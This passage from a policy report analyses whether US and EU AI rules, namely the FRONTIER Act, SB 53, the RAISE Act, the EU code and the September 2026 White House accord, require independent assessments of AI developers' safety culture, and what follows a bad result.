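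After a bad report, the company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether this was enough. A company could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill's section on verification sets no fine for an inadequate response. The Commerce Department could later write rules that make some corrections compulsory. The government could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which interviews about management would almost never reveal. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but calls for giving the government more ways to make companies fix shortcomings early.

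AI companies disagree about how strong the consequences of an assessment should be. In June 2026, Fathom compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals for assessing models. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would have given the government only an advisory role. A company that opposes a veto based on model tests would probably also oppose one based on interviews with its staff.

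### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

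The accord clauses reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not mention culture. The outside auditor's task is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system works without asking what happens to an engineer whose alert delays a launch. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing. Desai warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

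If the auditor finds a problem, the company's own team and board committee are supposed to make sure someone fixes it. The accord sets no penalty if they don't, but it says that turning its steps into law may make sense later.

### Where a culture assessment could fit

| Rule | Does it name culture? | Must an outsider assess the company? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary) | Yes, "a healthy risk culture" | Only "as appropriate" | Nothing specific to culture; the Commission can enforce the AI Act |
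| California's SB 53 | No | No | Fines for breaking the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Breaking the company's own framework is a violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not in its sections on audits and verification | Yes, including its governance practices | A written response and publication; suspension only for imminent catastrophic risk |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Yes, but only its controls and monitoring | The company is expected to fix the problem |

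No rule appears to require an independent safety culture assessment of an AI developer. The European code mentions safety culture but does not require an outsider to assess it. The FRONTIER Act would require an outside assessment, though not specifically of safety culture.

If the FRONTIER Act became law, the government might not need another statute to require safety culture assessments. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments, and it could specify that judging a company's governance practices includes finding out how managers treat warnings and the people who raise them. The bill also lets a verifier subcontract part of its work to specialists, so a firm that tests models could bring in people who know how to assess a culture. A developer might challenge such a requirement in court by arguing that governance and culture differ, so it would be safer to state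 the requirement in the Act itself.

The bill could also prevent states from requiring culture assessments. According to Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning third-party auditing and independent verification of catastrophic risk. A state that wanted culture assessments would then probably have to persuade Congress or the Commerce Department to require them.
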